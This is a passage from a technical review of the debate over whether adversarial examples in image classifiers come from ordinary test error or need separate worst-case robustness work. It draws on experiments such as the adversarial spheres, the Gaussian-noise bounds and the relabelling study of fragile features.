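They then trained the same network on a fixed set of a million points, which it went through many times. It again made no errors on 10 million random points from each sphere, but most of its coefficients were wrong. For this run, the paper reports 325 wrong coefficients and an estimated error rate of 10⁻²⁰ in one place, but 394 and 10⁻¹¹ in another. One caption also puts the training set at 100,000 points. These discrepancies matter little here, because on either set of figures at least 65% of the coefficients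 were wrong and no feasible test on random points would have revealed this.

An ordinary test could not have distinguished the network with no errors from the one with errors that an attacker could find, because both would score 100% on any test set that anyone could collect.

In another run, Gilmer and colleagues started the network from a perfect solution, with every coefficient in the allowed range. The network gave an inner point a probability of 0.0016 of being on the outer sphere and an outer point a probability of 0.9994. Training could still lower the loss a little, because the standard loss for classifiers reaches zero only when the network is completely certain. During training, the average loss on test points fell, but the loss on the worst points rose sharply and the number of coefficients outside that range grew. After 1,000 steps, the attack could find errors again.

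The average loss on new examples improved too, unlike in ordinary overfitting, where a model gets better on its training examples and worse on new ones. The formula for the ellipsoid shows how the average loss can improve while errors appear. If one coefficient rises from 0.8 to 1.5, errors appear around two opposite poles of the inner sphere, but at a typical point the weighted sum changes by only about 0.7/500, or 0.0014. Any small gain elsewhere can outweigh the effect of that change on the average loss, so minimising the average loss does not keep a single coefficient within its range.

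Supporters of the generalisation view can cite the run with unlimited data. Given enough data and a network whose form suited the problem, ordinary training removed every error, including those that only an attacker would have found. The comparison of the three designs also supports their view, since among networks with a measurable error rate, the distance to the nearest error increased as the error rate fell.

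Supporters of the worst-case view can answer that the conditions were exceptional. The right answer was an ellipsoid, the only shape the quadratic network can represent. The ReLU network received just as much data and still had errors within 0.18 of a typical point. The run that started from a perfect solution is better evidence for them, because training on the average loss led the network away from the robust solution it already had. An objective that included the worst points would have penalised the wrong coefficients.

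The two results are compatible. An average over an unlimited supply of points was enough to determine all 500 coefficients, while an average over a limited set left most of them loosely constrained. The disagreement therefore depends partly on whether real problems are closer to the first case or the second, and this cannot be determined from the sphere experiments.

### Errors next to the training points

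Training can also leave errors in places that are predictable without running an attack. Nagarajan and Kolter, in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (2019), trained a large ReLU network on spheres of radius 1 and 1.1. They then moved each training point straight out or in to the other sphere, a distance of 0.1, and gave it that sphere's label. The network misclassified every moved point, even when there were 65,536 of them. Yet it did well on test points, and a moved training point is a random point on its new sphere, just like a test point. When the outer sphere had a radius of 2, the network made no errors on the moved points or the test points.

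Bachmann, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Hofmann (2021) worked out why in *Uniform Convergence, Adversarial Spheres and a Simple Remedy*. If a ReLU network has no bias terms (the constants that a network adds to its weighted sums), multiplying its input by 1.11 multiplies its output by 1.11. The sign of the output doesn't change, so the network gives the same answer for a point on the inner sphere and the point directly outside it on the outer sphere. It can only use a point's direction from the centre, which is unrelated to the point's class.

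A bias on the output gives the network some access to the distance from the centre. Bachmann and colleagues analysed infinitely wide networks, for which training has an exact mathematical solution. If x is a point with output f(x), and moving it to the other sphere multiplies its length by ρ, the output at the new point is

ρ·f(x) + c(1 − ρ),

where c depends on the bias and the training set but not on x. Take radii of 1 and 1.11, with a target output of +1 on the inner sphere and −1 on the outer. Training brings the output at an inner training point to +1. Moved outwards, the point gets 1.11 − 0.11c, which is negative, as it should be, only if c is above 10.1. For an outer training point moved inwards, c has to be above 9.1.

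A larger bias raises c, and more data generally does too. If the classes are equally common, accuracy on the moved points should therefore jump from 0 to 50% and then to 100%. In 100 dimensions, Bachmann and colleagues saw these jumps at the training set sizes they had predicted. Increasing the bias alone also removed the errors, both in the infinite networks and in an ordinary network with two hidden layers of 1,000 units.

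Bachmann and colleagues conclude that the effect arises because only distance from the centre matters in this dataset, while the networks favour direction, and that it does not carry over directly to other data. Their remedy is easier than adversarial training but narrower. Full accuracy on the moved training points does not rule out errors elsewhere on the spheres, and the team did not search for them.

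### Classifiers built to be robust

Later work produced robust classifiers for the spheres in other ways. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* uses the distances between points. In high dimensions, two random inner points are almost always about 1.41 apart, and pairs that include an outer point are farther apart. The method links every pair of training points closer than about 1.49, so nearly all the inner points form one tightly linked group and the outer points have no links. A new point on the inner sphere links to this group, while one on the outer sphere remains unlinked.

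The classifier's features are eigenvectors of a matrix that describes these links. They assign numbers to the points so that linked points get similar values. Here the inner sphere gets one set of values and the outer sphere another, except for a fraction of points that shrinks exponentially as the number of dimensions grows. Changes of up to 0.0375, an eighth of the gap between the spheres, make no difference to the remaining points.

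High dimension helps here because the method relies on distances being predictable. At 500 dimensions they are not quite predictable enough. By the normal approximation, about 1 in 40,000 pairs with one point from each sphere would be close enough to link, so 1,000 training points on each sphere would produce about 25 stray links between the classes. At 2,000 dimensions there would be practically none. The result is consistent with Theorem 5.1, since the classifier is robust because of its extremely low error rate.

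Głuch and Urbanke (2019) build a robust classifier from any accurate one. They divide the space at random into cells narrower than the gap between the classes, so that no cell contains points from both spheres. The new classifier labels an input by a majority vote of the old classifier's answers on data points in the same cell. The vote is wrong only if the old classifier was wrong on at least half of the cell, so the error rate at most doubles. An attacker can change the answer only by moving the input into a cell with a different majority.

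This method is weak in high dimensions because most points in a cell are close to a wall. The distance it can guarantee shrinks in proportion to 1/n. Głuch and Urbanke argue that this is near the best possible for a classifier with the same error rate, but they assume that a cap grows much faster than it does. By their estimate, expanding a 1% cap in 500 dimensions by about 0.008 would cover half the sphere, but the true figure is 0.104. The best possible distance shrinks only as 1/√n, so at a fixed error rate their method falls further behind it as dimensions are added. They acknowledge that the guarantee may be unsatisfactory when the original classifier has a very low error rate, as the ReLU network above did.

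Both methods use prior information about the spheres. The first uses the typical distance between inner points, and the second uses the size of the gap. *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks* (Głuch and Urbanke, 2020) cites a more general learning algorithm, by Montasser and others, that can in theory achieve a small error rate under attack on any problem whose true boundary is an ellipsoid. The number of examples it needs grows at most as n⁴. For n = 500, that is about 60 billion, before any constant factor. The quadratic network needed less than a thousandth as many to reach a perfect solution by ordinary training.

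## The case that reducing ordinary error is the remedy

On the spheres, ordinary training with unlimited data removed every error from the quadratic network, and so removed its adversarial examples too. Supporters of the generalisation view expect something similar for photographs, but they disagree about which errors must be removed. People tend to use the name "generalisation view" for three separate claims.

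Some claim that a low error rate on the standard test set is enough for robustness. Gilmer and colleagues drew this conclusion only for the spheres. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, report that many researchers expected it to hold more widely because, if adversarial examples come from faults such as overfitting, better models would not have them. Engstrom's team think this expectation is wrong.

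Ford and colleagues argue instead that the errors to reduce are those in noise and other unfamiliar conditions. They accept reports that adversarial training lowers accuracy on clean images (images with nothing added) and see no conflict, because they link errors under attack to errors on noisy images. Gilmer makes the case most bluntly in the talk *The Robustness Problem*, defining adversarial examples as "the nearest error" and asking why anyone would defend against that error in particular. Gilmer wants researchers to study distribution shift instead.

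The most hopeful claim is that models will become robust as they become more capable, without anyone working on robustness. A commenter on the forum LessWrong wrote in 2018 that this would follow if test error and adversarial vulnerability turned out to be one problem.

Ford and colleagues argue firmly that a model must have low error under random noise to withstand an attacker. Whether low error under noise is also sufficient depends on the shape of the error set.

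### From an error rate in noise to a distance

A linear classifier changes its answer at a flat boundary. Let d be the distance from an image x to that boundary. Gaussian noise adds an independent, normally distributed number with standard deviation σ to each of the image's n colour values. Assume the noise never changes the right label, so every noisy copy beyond the boundary is misclassified.

Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary matters. It is a weighted sum of the n normal numbers, and the squares of the weights add up to 1, so it is itself normal with standard deviation σ, whatever n is. A noisy copy crosses the boundary when this part exceeds d. If Z is a standard normal number, the error rate in noise is

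μ = P[σZ > d] = Φ(−d/σ),

and solving for d gives

d = −σΦ⁻¹(μ).

The minus sign makes the distance positive, because Φ⁻¹(μ) is negative when μ is below one half. The identity is also useful outside this debate. *Distribution-Robust Halfspace Testing* (2026), a paper on checking whether an unknown rule is linear, uses it with σ = 1 to estimate a point's distance from the boundary by adding noise and counting how often the answer stays the same.

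Ford and colleagues consider a 1% error rate under noise with σ = 0.1. Since Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33, there must be an error at distance 0.23. That distance does not depend on the number of dimensions, n, but the typical length of the noise, σ√n, does. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so the noise typically has length 5.54, about 24 times the distance to the error.

| Colour values | Typical length of noise at σ = 0.1 | Distance to the nearest error | Ratio |
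|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.7 |
| 3,072 (CIFAR-10) | 5.54 | 0.23 | 24 |
| 150,528 (224 by 224 photograph) | 38.8 | 0.23 | 167 |

If the boundary is equally flat in both cases, the nearest error is farther away than a typical noisy copy in three dimensions, but in a photograph it is so much closer that it looks like a different kind of defect. In an example on this scale from Gilmer's talk, if random changes of length 79 cause errors 1% of the time, there is an adversarial example at a distance of about 0.5.

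The formula can also be used to calculate how low the error rate in noise must be for a given level of robustness, and the answer is discouragingly low. Ford and colleagues judge that changes of length below 5 are almost invisible in an ImageNet photograph. For a linear model to have no error within that distance, its error rate in very heavy noise (σ = 0.6) would have to be below 10⁻¹⁵, which is too low to confirm by sampling.

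### How flat is a network's boundary?

A neural network's boundary is not flat, so the formula might not apply to it. To find out, Ford and colleagues measured the σ at which 1% of each test image's noisy copies became errors, and the distance from the image to the nearest error that PGD could find, up to a maximum of 1. If the boundary near an image were flat, the distance would be 2.33 times σ.

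They tested this on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, using networks with ordinary training and networks trained on noisy images. On CIFAR-10 they also tested Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network. Most of the results lay close to the line for a linear model. The adversarially trained network was furthest from the line, because its nearest errors were farther away than its performance in noise would predict. Training on noise and adversarial training each improved both measurements, but training on noise increased σ more and adversarial training increased the distance to the nearest error more.

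This is the main evidence for the view as it applies to clean photographs. Attacks find errors at roughly the distance a very simple model predicts from the same networks' performance on noisy images, so no special theory is needed to explain why the errors are so close.

The fit is looser for single images. The team drew flat slices through image space, each containing a clean image, an error found with noise and an error found with PGD. In the slices they feature, the two errors lie in one region with a nearly straight edge. One slice starts from a photograph of a panda. At σ = 0.08, the network labelled 0.1% of noisy copies "miniature poodle". The formula predicts that the nearest such error is 0.25 away, and PGD found one at 0.19. But an attack that could aim for any wrong label found an error at 0.024. If the boundary were flat at that distance, 38% of noisy copies would be errors, so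 either the network mislabelled far more of them than the 0.1% it called poodles, or its boundary bends sharply near this image.

(For the CIFAR-10 slice, the paper's numbers do not quite agree. It gives an error rate of 0.21% at σ = 0.04 and a predicted distance of 0.081. The formula gives 0.11 for that rate, and the printed distance would fit a rate of 2.1%. PGD found an error at 0.16.)

### A theorem about noisy images

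The second part of the argument needs no assumption about the boundary. It uses the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which is the counterpart, for normally distributed points, of the inequality for caps on the sphere. Among all error sets with a given probability, a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary, has the fewest points near it.

Let q be the distribution of noisy copies of one image, and let μ be the probability that a random copy falls in the error set E. Then for every distance ε,

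P[d(x, E) ≤ ε] ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ) + ε/σ), with x drawn from q.

The right-hand side reaches one half when ε = −σΦ⁻¹(μ). So if μ is below one half, the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error is at most −σΦ⁻¹(μ) for any classifier. This bound matches the linear formula because a half-space is the best case.

In the linear formula, though, d is the distance from the clean image to the nearest error, while the inequality is about distances from the noisy copies, which can be very different. At σ = 0.1, nearly all noisy copies of a CIFAR-10 image are about 5.5 away from the clean image. Suppose the classifier gets everything right within 5.71 of the clean image and everything wrong beyond that. About 1% of noisy copies are then errors, and the median copy is only 0.17 from an error, well inside the limit of 0.23, even though the clean image is 5.71 from one. No real network is likely to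 have an error set like this, but the theorem allows it, so an error rate in noise does not by itself prove that clean images have errors nearby. For clean images, the case depends on measurements of how flat the boundary is.

For noisy images, Ford and colleagues compared five networks with the limit. They drew 1,000 noisy copies of each test image, ran 200 steps of PGD from each copy and took the median distance to an error. All five were already close to the largest distance possible at their error rates. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network did better than the ordinary one mainly because it made fewer errors in noise. A network this close to the limit can hardly improve except by making fewer errors, as was true of most of the networks on the spheres.

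### Defences that failed twice, and one that did not fit

If noise and attacks expose the same errors, training against one should help with the other, and a defence that doesn't reduce errors on noisy inputs should be suspect.

The first prediction held up fairly well. On a CIFAR-10 version of the corruption benchmark by Hendrycks and Dietterich, average accuracy was 76.3% with ordinary training, 80.9% with adversarial training, and 81.2% with training on noise with σ up to 0.1. Raising the limit on σ to 0.4 lowered the average to 74.7%, below ordinary training. Adversarial training also did worse than ordinary training on some corruptions, notably fog and low contrast. On ImageNet, noise training raised the average from 45.0% to 52.6%. Noise training also improved robustness to small attacks, though less than adversarial training did.

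Ford and colleagues tested the second prediction on several published ImageNet defences that later work had broken. Some compressed the image or reduced the number of brightness levels, others removed noise from it, and one resized and padded it at random. These methods had appeared to work because they disrupted the gradients that an attack follows, so the attacks missed errors that were still there. None of them improved accuracy in Gaussian noise. If the inventors had tested their defences in noise, which takes much less work than a thorough attack, they would have had reason to doubt them. Hundreds of papers had proposed defences by then, but the team knew of only one whose reported robustness a third party had confirmed, Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training.

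But the same check would have raised a false alarm about Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network. Its robustness to small changes in each pixel is real, yet Ford and colleagues found that it copes with most kinds of noise worse than an ordinary network:

| Test on MNIST | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Clean digits | 99.2% | 98.4% |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.3 | 96.9% | 78.2% |
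| Pepper noise, p = 0.2 | 81.4% | 27.5% |
| Noise along the 100 main directions of variation | 63.3% | 47.1% |
| Random small shifts of pixels | 89.5% | 93.2% |

The network seems to have learned to first turn each pixel pure black or pure white. Most MNIST pixels are already close to one or the other, so a cut-off at 0.5 cancels any change of up to 0.3. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3 has no maximum size, so it would push about 5% of the pixels, or some 37 per digit, across the cut-off.

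Ford and colleagues attribute the exception to the network's nonlinear behaviour and treat it as overfitting to one measure of distance. That is a fair criticism of the network's usefulness, but the exception also shows that robustness to a particular attack and robustness to noise may not go together when a defence exploits some peculiarity of the data. The link between them therefore usually holds, but a designer can deliberately break it.

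Low error in noise is also hard to achieve. When the team trained a CIFAR-10 network on noise at σ = 0.15, it reached 99.9% accuracy on noisy training images but only 77.5% on noisy test images. At σ = 0.25, accuracy was 99.4% in training and 62.2% in testing. For a network trained and tested at σ = 0.1, about 40% of test images had an error rate of at least 1 in 1,000, so the failures were not confined to a few hard images. By the linear formula, each of those images has an error within a distance of 0.31.

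### A wider meaning for "robustness"

Also in 2019, Justin Gilmer and Dan Hendrycks extended the argument beyond Gaussian noise in a comment on a paper by Ilyas and colleagues. That paper had argued that networks are vulnerable because they rely on patterns in the data that do predict the label but that people cannot see and attackers can easily change. Gilmer and Hendrycks agreed, and replied that this was a special case of the familiar tendency of models to learn superficial regularities and fail when those regularities change, whether through an attack or through natural causes such as weather.

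One of their examples used photographs with everything filtered out except the finest detail. These look uniformly grey to a person, yet a network trained on them classified 50% of ImageNet test images correctly. Useful patterns that people overlook are evidently common, and small attacks are not the only things that can disturb them. Gilmer makes the same point in the talk with a toy classifier that tells apples from oranges by checking whether a photograph has more red pixels than orange ones. It could score 100% on a test set from the same source and still misclassify fruit of an unusual colour.

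Gilmer and Hendrycks concluded that researchers had focused too narrowly on tiny changes with a limited norm. They wanted harder and more varied tests, and they expected attackers to keep finding errors as long as models failed under distribution shift. Ford and colleagues found good evidence of that brittleness without involving an adversary. Their noise-trained ImageNet network scored 57% on the benchmark's strongest Gaussian noise, but only 10% when the noisy pictures had also gone through JPEG compression, which people can barely notice.

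Engstrom and colleagues, who wrote the paper under discussion, agreed that small norm-limited changes are a tiny part of what models should withstand, but they disputed that better models would be enough. They described two possible worlds. In World 1, a network is fragile because it relies on features that don't help it classify new images, and a better network would not use them. In World 2, the fragile features do help, so training for accuracy favours keeping them.

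Their evidence for World 2 comes from a training experiment. They altered images with an attack aimed at a different class, labelled each image with that class, and trained a new network on the result. To a person, all the labels looked wrong. The new network still did well on ordinary test images, which it could not have done if the attack had changed only useless features. They accept that some adversarial examples come from plain faults, and they credit another commenter with building examples of that kind.

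This is a serious objection to the claim that low test error suffices, since a useful but fragile feature lowers test error. It is a much weaker objection to the claim about noise and shift, because if noise wipes out a feature, a network that depends on it will lose accuracy on noisy images, and a broad enough set of tests will show the loss. Engstrom and colleagues accept that failure in noise can be a sign of such features. The remaining question is how broad the tests must be, and Gilmer's experience gives reason for caution. According to the talk, training a network on fog-like noise made it perform worse on the benchmark's actual fog.

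### If the two problems are one

In 2018 the argument reached people deciding what to work on. *Critch on career advice for junior AI-x-risk-concerned researchers*, a LessWrong post, published an email by Andrew Critch on how to advise people worried that AI could threaten human survival (an existential risk, or "x-risk"). Critch was uneasy about sending them into capabilities research, which aims to make AI systems more capable. He thought they might feel pressure to pretend their work was "relevant to safety", and that their presence could then create a false sense of security.

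A commenter doubted that the two kinds of research were so distinct. Making systems learn from less data, for instance, looks like capabilities research but might also help them learn what people value. When the discussion turned to whether deep learning is unusually prone to adversarial examples, a participant called catherio cited *Adversarial Spheres* and said that some researchers had begun to suspect that adversarial vulnerability and test error "may not even be two separate problems". Catherio believed that any model built mostly from linear parts in a high-dimensional space will have adversarial examples close by if it makes any errors at all.

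The first commenter answered with a picture of red polka dots on a white sheet. Like the blot and the dots in the square, it shows that errors covering the same area can lie near a typical point or far from it. The commenter added that the picture might mislead in high dimensions, and it does mislead on the sphere.

The commenter then inferred that, if the two problems are linked as closely as catherio suggested, capabilities research that reduces test error also makes systems safer, and safety research that reduces adversarial vulnerability also makes them more capable. At the extreme, the commenter wrote, "software advances are all good and hardware advances are all bad".

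The commenter put this forward as a conditional, and the evidence only partly supports the condition. A lower error rate raises the theorems' upper limit on the distance to the nearest error, but a network's nearest error can still be closer than that limit. Work on robustness does not reliably improve ordinary accuracy, either. When Ford and colleagues trained ImageNet networks on noise, accuracy on clean test images fell from 75.9% to 74.2% at σ = 0.4 and to 72.4% at σ = 0.8. They also argue that adversarial errors are linked to errors in noise and under distribution shift. If they are right, a capabilities researcher who improves only the clean test score cannot claim to have improved robustness. Critch's worry about convenient rationalisations seems apt here, because researchers can easily tell themselves that their work helps safety because it lowers test error.

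### Stable in noise, open to attack

The most direct challenge to the noise argument is *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers* (Sutton, Zhou and colleagues, 2023). The researchers trained small networks to tell pairs of classes apart, such as aeroplanes and cats. For each image that an attack could cause a network to misclassify, they measured the size of the smallest change that did so. They then tried 2,000 random changes of up to two, five and ten times that size, and counted the images for which at least one caused an error.

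On a representative selection of CIFAR-10 pairs, the median network classified 95.8% of test images correctly, and the attack succeeded on 90% of those. Random changes of up to twice the attack's length caused errors on 0.17% of the vulnerable images, rising to 2.6% at five times the length and 41% at ten times. On ImageNet, the standard network ResNet-50 was vulnerable on 94% of the images it classified correctly, but random changes ten times as long as the attack caused errors on only 2.5% of the vulnerable images. Sutton and colleagues conclude that random noise is an inefficient way to detect or eliminate adversarial examples.

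This sounds like a refutation of Ford and colleagues, but the two teams start from the same geometry. In their first theorem, Sutton and colleagues also assume a flat boundary, at distance ε from the image. If random changes come evenly from a ball of radius δ, where δ is at least ε, the chance that one crosses the boundary is at most

½(1 − ε²/δ²)^(n/2),

which shrinks exponentially as n grows. The linear formula gives much the same answer. Noise of length kε has σ = kε/√n, so its error rate is Φ(−√n/k). For a CIFAR-10 image and k = 10, that is about 15 in a billion. The rate reaches 1% only when the noise is 24 times as long as the attack, and for a large photograph it has to be 167 times as long. Noise ten times the length of the attack may look drastic, but by this standard it is mild.

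If anything, the small networks made more errors in noise than a flat boundary would predict. With such a boundary at the distance of the attack, 2,000 random changes would almost never produce an error, even at ten times that length, but they produced at least one on 41% of the vulnerable images. The most likely reason is that the attack was weak. It followed the gradient at the original image in a straight line, so there were probably closer errors in other directions. For a photograph of a cat shown in the paper, the attack needed a change of length 1.94, and 83 of the 2,000 random changes, each about ten times that long, caused an error. From that rate, the linear formula predicts an error at a distance of 0.61. For a photograph of an aeroplane, the attack needed 0.39 and the formula gives 0.20. These shorter distances suggest that the attack missed closer errors, although a curved boundary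 could also explain the difference.

The results are therefore consistent, and they show how a noise test has to work. An engineer who fixes the length of the noise at a few times that of a plausible attack will see no errors and may wrongly conclude that the model is safe. Ford and colleagues instead raise the noise until 1% of copies fail, which takes only a few hundred samples to detect, and calculate the distance to the boundary from there. This is practical in any number of dimensions. However, the calculation extends a flat boundary inwards from points far from the image, so it is inaccurate wherever the boundary bends, as it may have done for the panda.

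Ford and colleagues found that training on noise moderately improves robustness to attacks, but Sutton and colleagues found next to no benefit. In the latter's tests on images of aeroplanes and cars, the attack succeeded on 85.6% of test images after training with mild noise, against 86.9% without it, and the average length of a successful perturbation fell from 1.25 to 0.69. Heavier noise made the necessary perturbations longer but greatly reduced accuracy. The two teams used networks of different sizes on different kinds of task, so it is hard to say which result is more typical, but neither found that noise training came close to solving the problem.

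Linear regression is a simpler setting that shows why random changes of a fixed length are such a weak test. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* analyses it for normally distributed inputs. The loss of accuracy from requiring a model to withstand all but a small fraction of possible changes disappears as the number of dimensions, n, grows, but the loss from requiring it to withstand every change remains. A change of length ε can move a linear prediction by up to ε times the length of the weight vector, but a random change typically moves it by only 1/√n of that, so almost any model passes the random test when n is large.

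### Tests of the link on recent models

Two studies from 2025 bear on whether models that do better under ordinary damage also do better under attack. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 image models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. They altered pictures in six ways, including random changes, overlaid geometric patterns, the ImageNet-C corruptions and changes of artistic style. The share of correct answers that became wrong after these alterations fell by about 3 percentage points for every tenfold increase in training data, from 36% at the small end of their fitted line to 23% at the large end. Larger models also did better, and the best one lost only 10% of its correct answers.

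This supports the part of the generalisation view that concerns ordinary damage, which does seem to matter less as models and datasets grow. It cannot settle the part about attacks because, although the title includes adversarial robustness, none of the six alterations involves a search for the nearest error, and Zimmerli and colleagues set no limit on the size of the changes.

In *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025) searched for worst-case errors in 118 vision models. They attacked each model with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, at three very small strengths (a quarter, a half and one brightness level out of 255 per pixel). They then compared the results with each model's average score on a group of engineering benchmarks, which measure performance on distorted and unfamiliar images. The scores explained at most 27% of the variation in robustness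 between models (a correlation of about 0.5). At the strongest of the three attacks, the relationship was no longer statistically significant.

A correlation of 0.5 is moderate, and an average over many benchmarks hides the differences between them. Hoak and colleagues found that the correlations between individual engineering benchmarks and robustness ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative. The best predictors included tests of whether a model recognises an object by its shape when the texture suggests something else. Unlike Ford and colleagues, Hoak and colleagues did not measure how much Gaussian noise each image could take before errors appeared, so their result does not test the linear formula. It does count against the looser claim that a model with good scores under distortion and shift will also be hard to attack, because the average engineering score was a fairly poor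 guide to how these 118 models fared against AutoAttack.

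## The case that worst-case errors need separate work

Supporters of the worst-case view agree that fewer ordinary errors are better, but they give four reasons to still expect errors near ordinary inputs. Attackers can exploit errors that are too rare to affect an error rate. Training for accuracy encourages networks to rely on fragile patterns. A robust classifier may need more data than an accurate one, and it may also need more parameters.

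### Errors with no volume

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) argues that a classifier that makes mistakes in a larger volume of the input space should only be easier to attack. Ian Goodfellow, who co-wrote both this paper and *Adversarial Spheres*, disagrees and explains why in a separate subsection. Both sides of the dispute therefore accept the same theorem.

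Goodfellow's example is the fast gradient sign method, which takes an image and a perturbation size ε and produces exactly one altered image. Most undefended networks are very likely to misclassify that image, as in the 2014 tests on MNIST. But the image is a single point in the input space and has zero volume, so correcting the classifier's answer there would leave its error rate unchanged.

For security, Goodfellow argued, it matters more whether errors are easy to find, whether many models share them, and whether an attacker can repeat them. Suppose a spam filter misses only one message in a million, but always misses those that contain a certain string of characters. Once a spammer discovers the string, they can put it in every message, and the filter's error rate in use rises far above one in a million.

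Goodfellow therefore wanted tests to resemble the conditions of actual use, including how often an attacker is present. If that share is q, the expected accuracy of a model is

(1 − q) × (accuracy on ordinary inputs) + q × (accuracy under attack).

In a comparison that Goodfellow cited, one defended model was a better choice than an undefended one only if q was at least 7.1%. Another defended model was not the best choice at any value of q. These results depend on the comparison's ten-step attack, and a stronger attack would probably raise the 7.1% threshold.

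The co-authors argue that the volume of errors matters when nobody knows what an attacker wants or can do. Each additional error is then one more that somebody might find, and each one helps an attacker who just submits ordinary inputs until one fails.

The volume of an error set is a poor guide to how hard its errors are for an attacker to find. A network's output changes continuously with its input, so any confident error is surrounded by at least a small ball of other errors, which gives the error set some volume. In the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, halving the radius of that ball divides its volume by about 10⁹²⁵, but an attacker who can follow the gradient only has to be twice as precise.

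### Patterns that people cannot see

The relabelling experiment that Engstrom's team cited as evidence for World 2 comes from their earlier paper, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019). They define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive. It is robust if the average stays positive when an attacker makes the worst allowed change to every input.

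Suppose two features both have an average of 0.5, and an attacker can shift the first by 0.1 and the second by 0.8. Under attack, the first feature's average is still 0.4, but the second's falls to −0.3, so it indicates the wrong class. Training for accuracy does not favour the more robust first feature, because both are equally useful on ordinary inputs.

The relabelling experiment tested whether real images contain useful but fragile features. Ilyas and colleagues used PGD to alter each training image slightly until a standard network misclassified it, then labelled the image with that wrong class. With these labels, only fragile features should help a new network learn.

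In one version they chose the wrong class at random, and in the other they used a fixed rule that gave every altered dog, for example, the same wrong label. They ran both versions on CIFAR-10 and on an ImageNet variant with fewer, broader classes.

| Training images | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images | Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
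| Altered images, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, labels by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The version with the fixed rule is the stronger evidence, although its scores are lower. With random labels, the attack may push a robust feature slightly towards the new class, and a network could learn from that. Engstrom and colleagues accept that such leakage happens. With the fixed rule, anything a person can recognise leads to the wrong answer, so a network that learned what dogs look like would mislabel ordinary dogs every time. A score of 43.7% on CIFAR-10, where guessing would score 10%, therefore means that the network learned mostly from patterns that the attack had added and that people cannot see.

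This also explains why one attack often works on many models, which was one of Goodfellow's concerns. Networks trained separately on similar data tend to learn the same fragile patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on images altered to fool a ResNet-50. The designs that learned most from those images were also most often fooled by attacks on the ResNet-50.

The team then tried to remove the fragile patterns from the data. For each training image, they started from an unrelated picture and adjusted it until an adversarially trained network responded to it as it did to the original. Ordinary training on the new pictures produced a fairly robust network. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated this on CIFAR-10 and found that the gain was real but limited:

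| Training | No attack | Changes up to 3/255 per pixel | Changes up to 8/255 per pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 94.1% | 3.7% | 0.7% |
| Ordinary, filtered images | 84.5% | 42.2% | 2.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 87.8% | 83.2% | 61.6% |

Ilyas and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples will remain a problem unless training explicitly discourages networks from using fragile features. They also describe a two-class problem in which many rules are perfectly accurate. Training with any standard loss leads to a fragile rule, while adversarial training finds one that is both accurate and robust. The fragile rule already makes no errors on ordinary data, so lowering the ordinary error rate cannot make it more robust. On the spheres, training also led the quadratic network away from the perfect solution it started with.

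### Some adversarial examples are just bugs

Preetum Nakkiran's reply to Ilyas and colleagues, "Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too", introduced an attack that had to fool one network without changing the answers of other, identically trained networks. If the altered images contained real patterns from the data, the other networks would have responded to them too. A new network trained on these images, labelled with the wrong classes, learned almost nothing about ordinary images. When Crawford's team repeated the test, accuracy was 11.3% with random labels and 7.8% with the fixed rule, compared with 62.0% and 33.4% for images from a standard attack.

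Nakkiran also built a dataset on which standard networks became vulnerable only if some labels were wrong or the networks overfitted. Ilyas and colleagues accept both results but reply that fixing bugs will not remove the adversarial examples that come from useful features.

Crawford and colleagues estimated how common each kind is. They trained four copies of a network from different random starting points and compared the copies' average output before and after an attack on the original network. If the output barely changed, the attack had exploited a peculiarity of the original network, and they call this an adversarial bug. If the output changed as much as it would between two ordinary images of different classes, the attack had altered patterns that all the copies used. Scores run from 0 for no change to 1 for a full change of class, and in the table, scores below 0.1 count as bugs.

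| Largest change per pixel | Accuracy under attack | Share of successful attacks that used bugs |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 66.5% | 64.3% |
| 3/255 | 3.7% | 39.6% |
| 5/255 | 0.7% | 14.5% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.2% |

The smallest successful attacks mostly exploit bugs, and larger ones mostly exploit fragile features, though the boundary is not sharp. The method assumes that all the copies learn much the same patterns, but a separate check also supports the distinction. When the team randomly cropped, flipped, rotated and recoloured images from Nakkiran's kind of attack, the network returned to the right answer for 86% of them. After the same changes, it kept the wrong answer for 95% of images from a standard attack.

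The distinction matters because better ordinary training seems to remove the bugs. Sharpness-aware minimisation is a training method that looks for weights at which the loss stays low even if the weights change a little, without using attacks on the inputs. In Crawford's tests it raised accuracy under the smallest attack from 66.5% to 79.1% and cut the share of bugs from 64.3% to 27.8%. But it didn't make the fragile features harder to manipulate. The average ℓ2 change needed was 0.38 with or without the method, compared with 1.61 after adversarial training. On this evidence, better generalisation can deal with the bugs, as the generalisation view holds, but the fragile features need the separate work that the worst-case view calls for.

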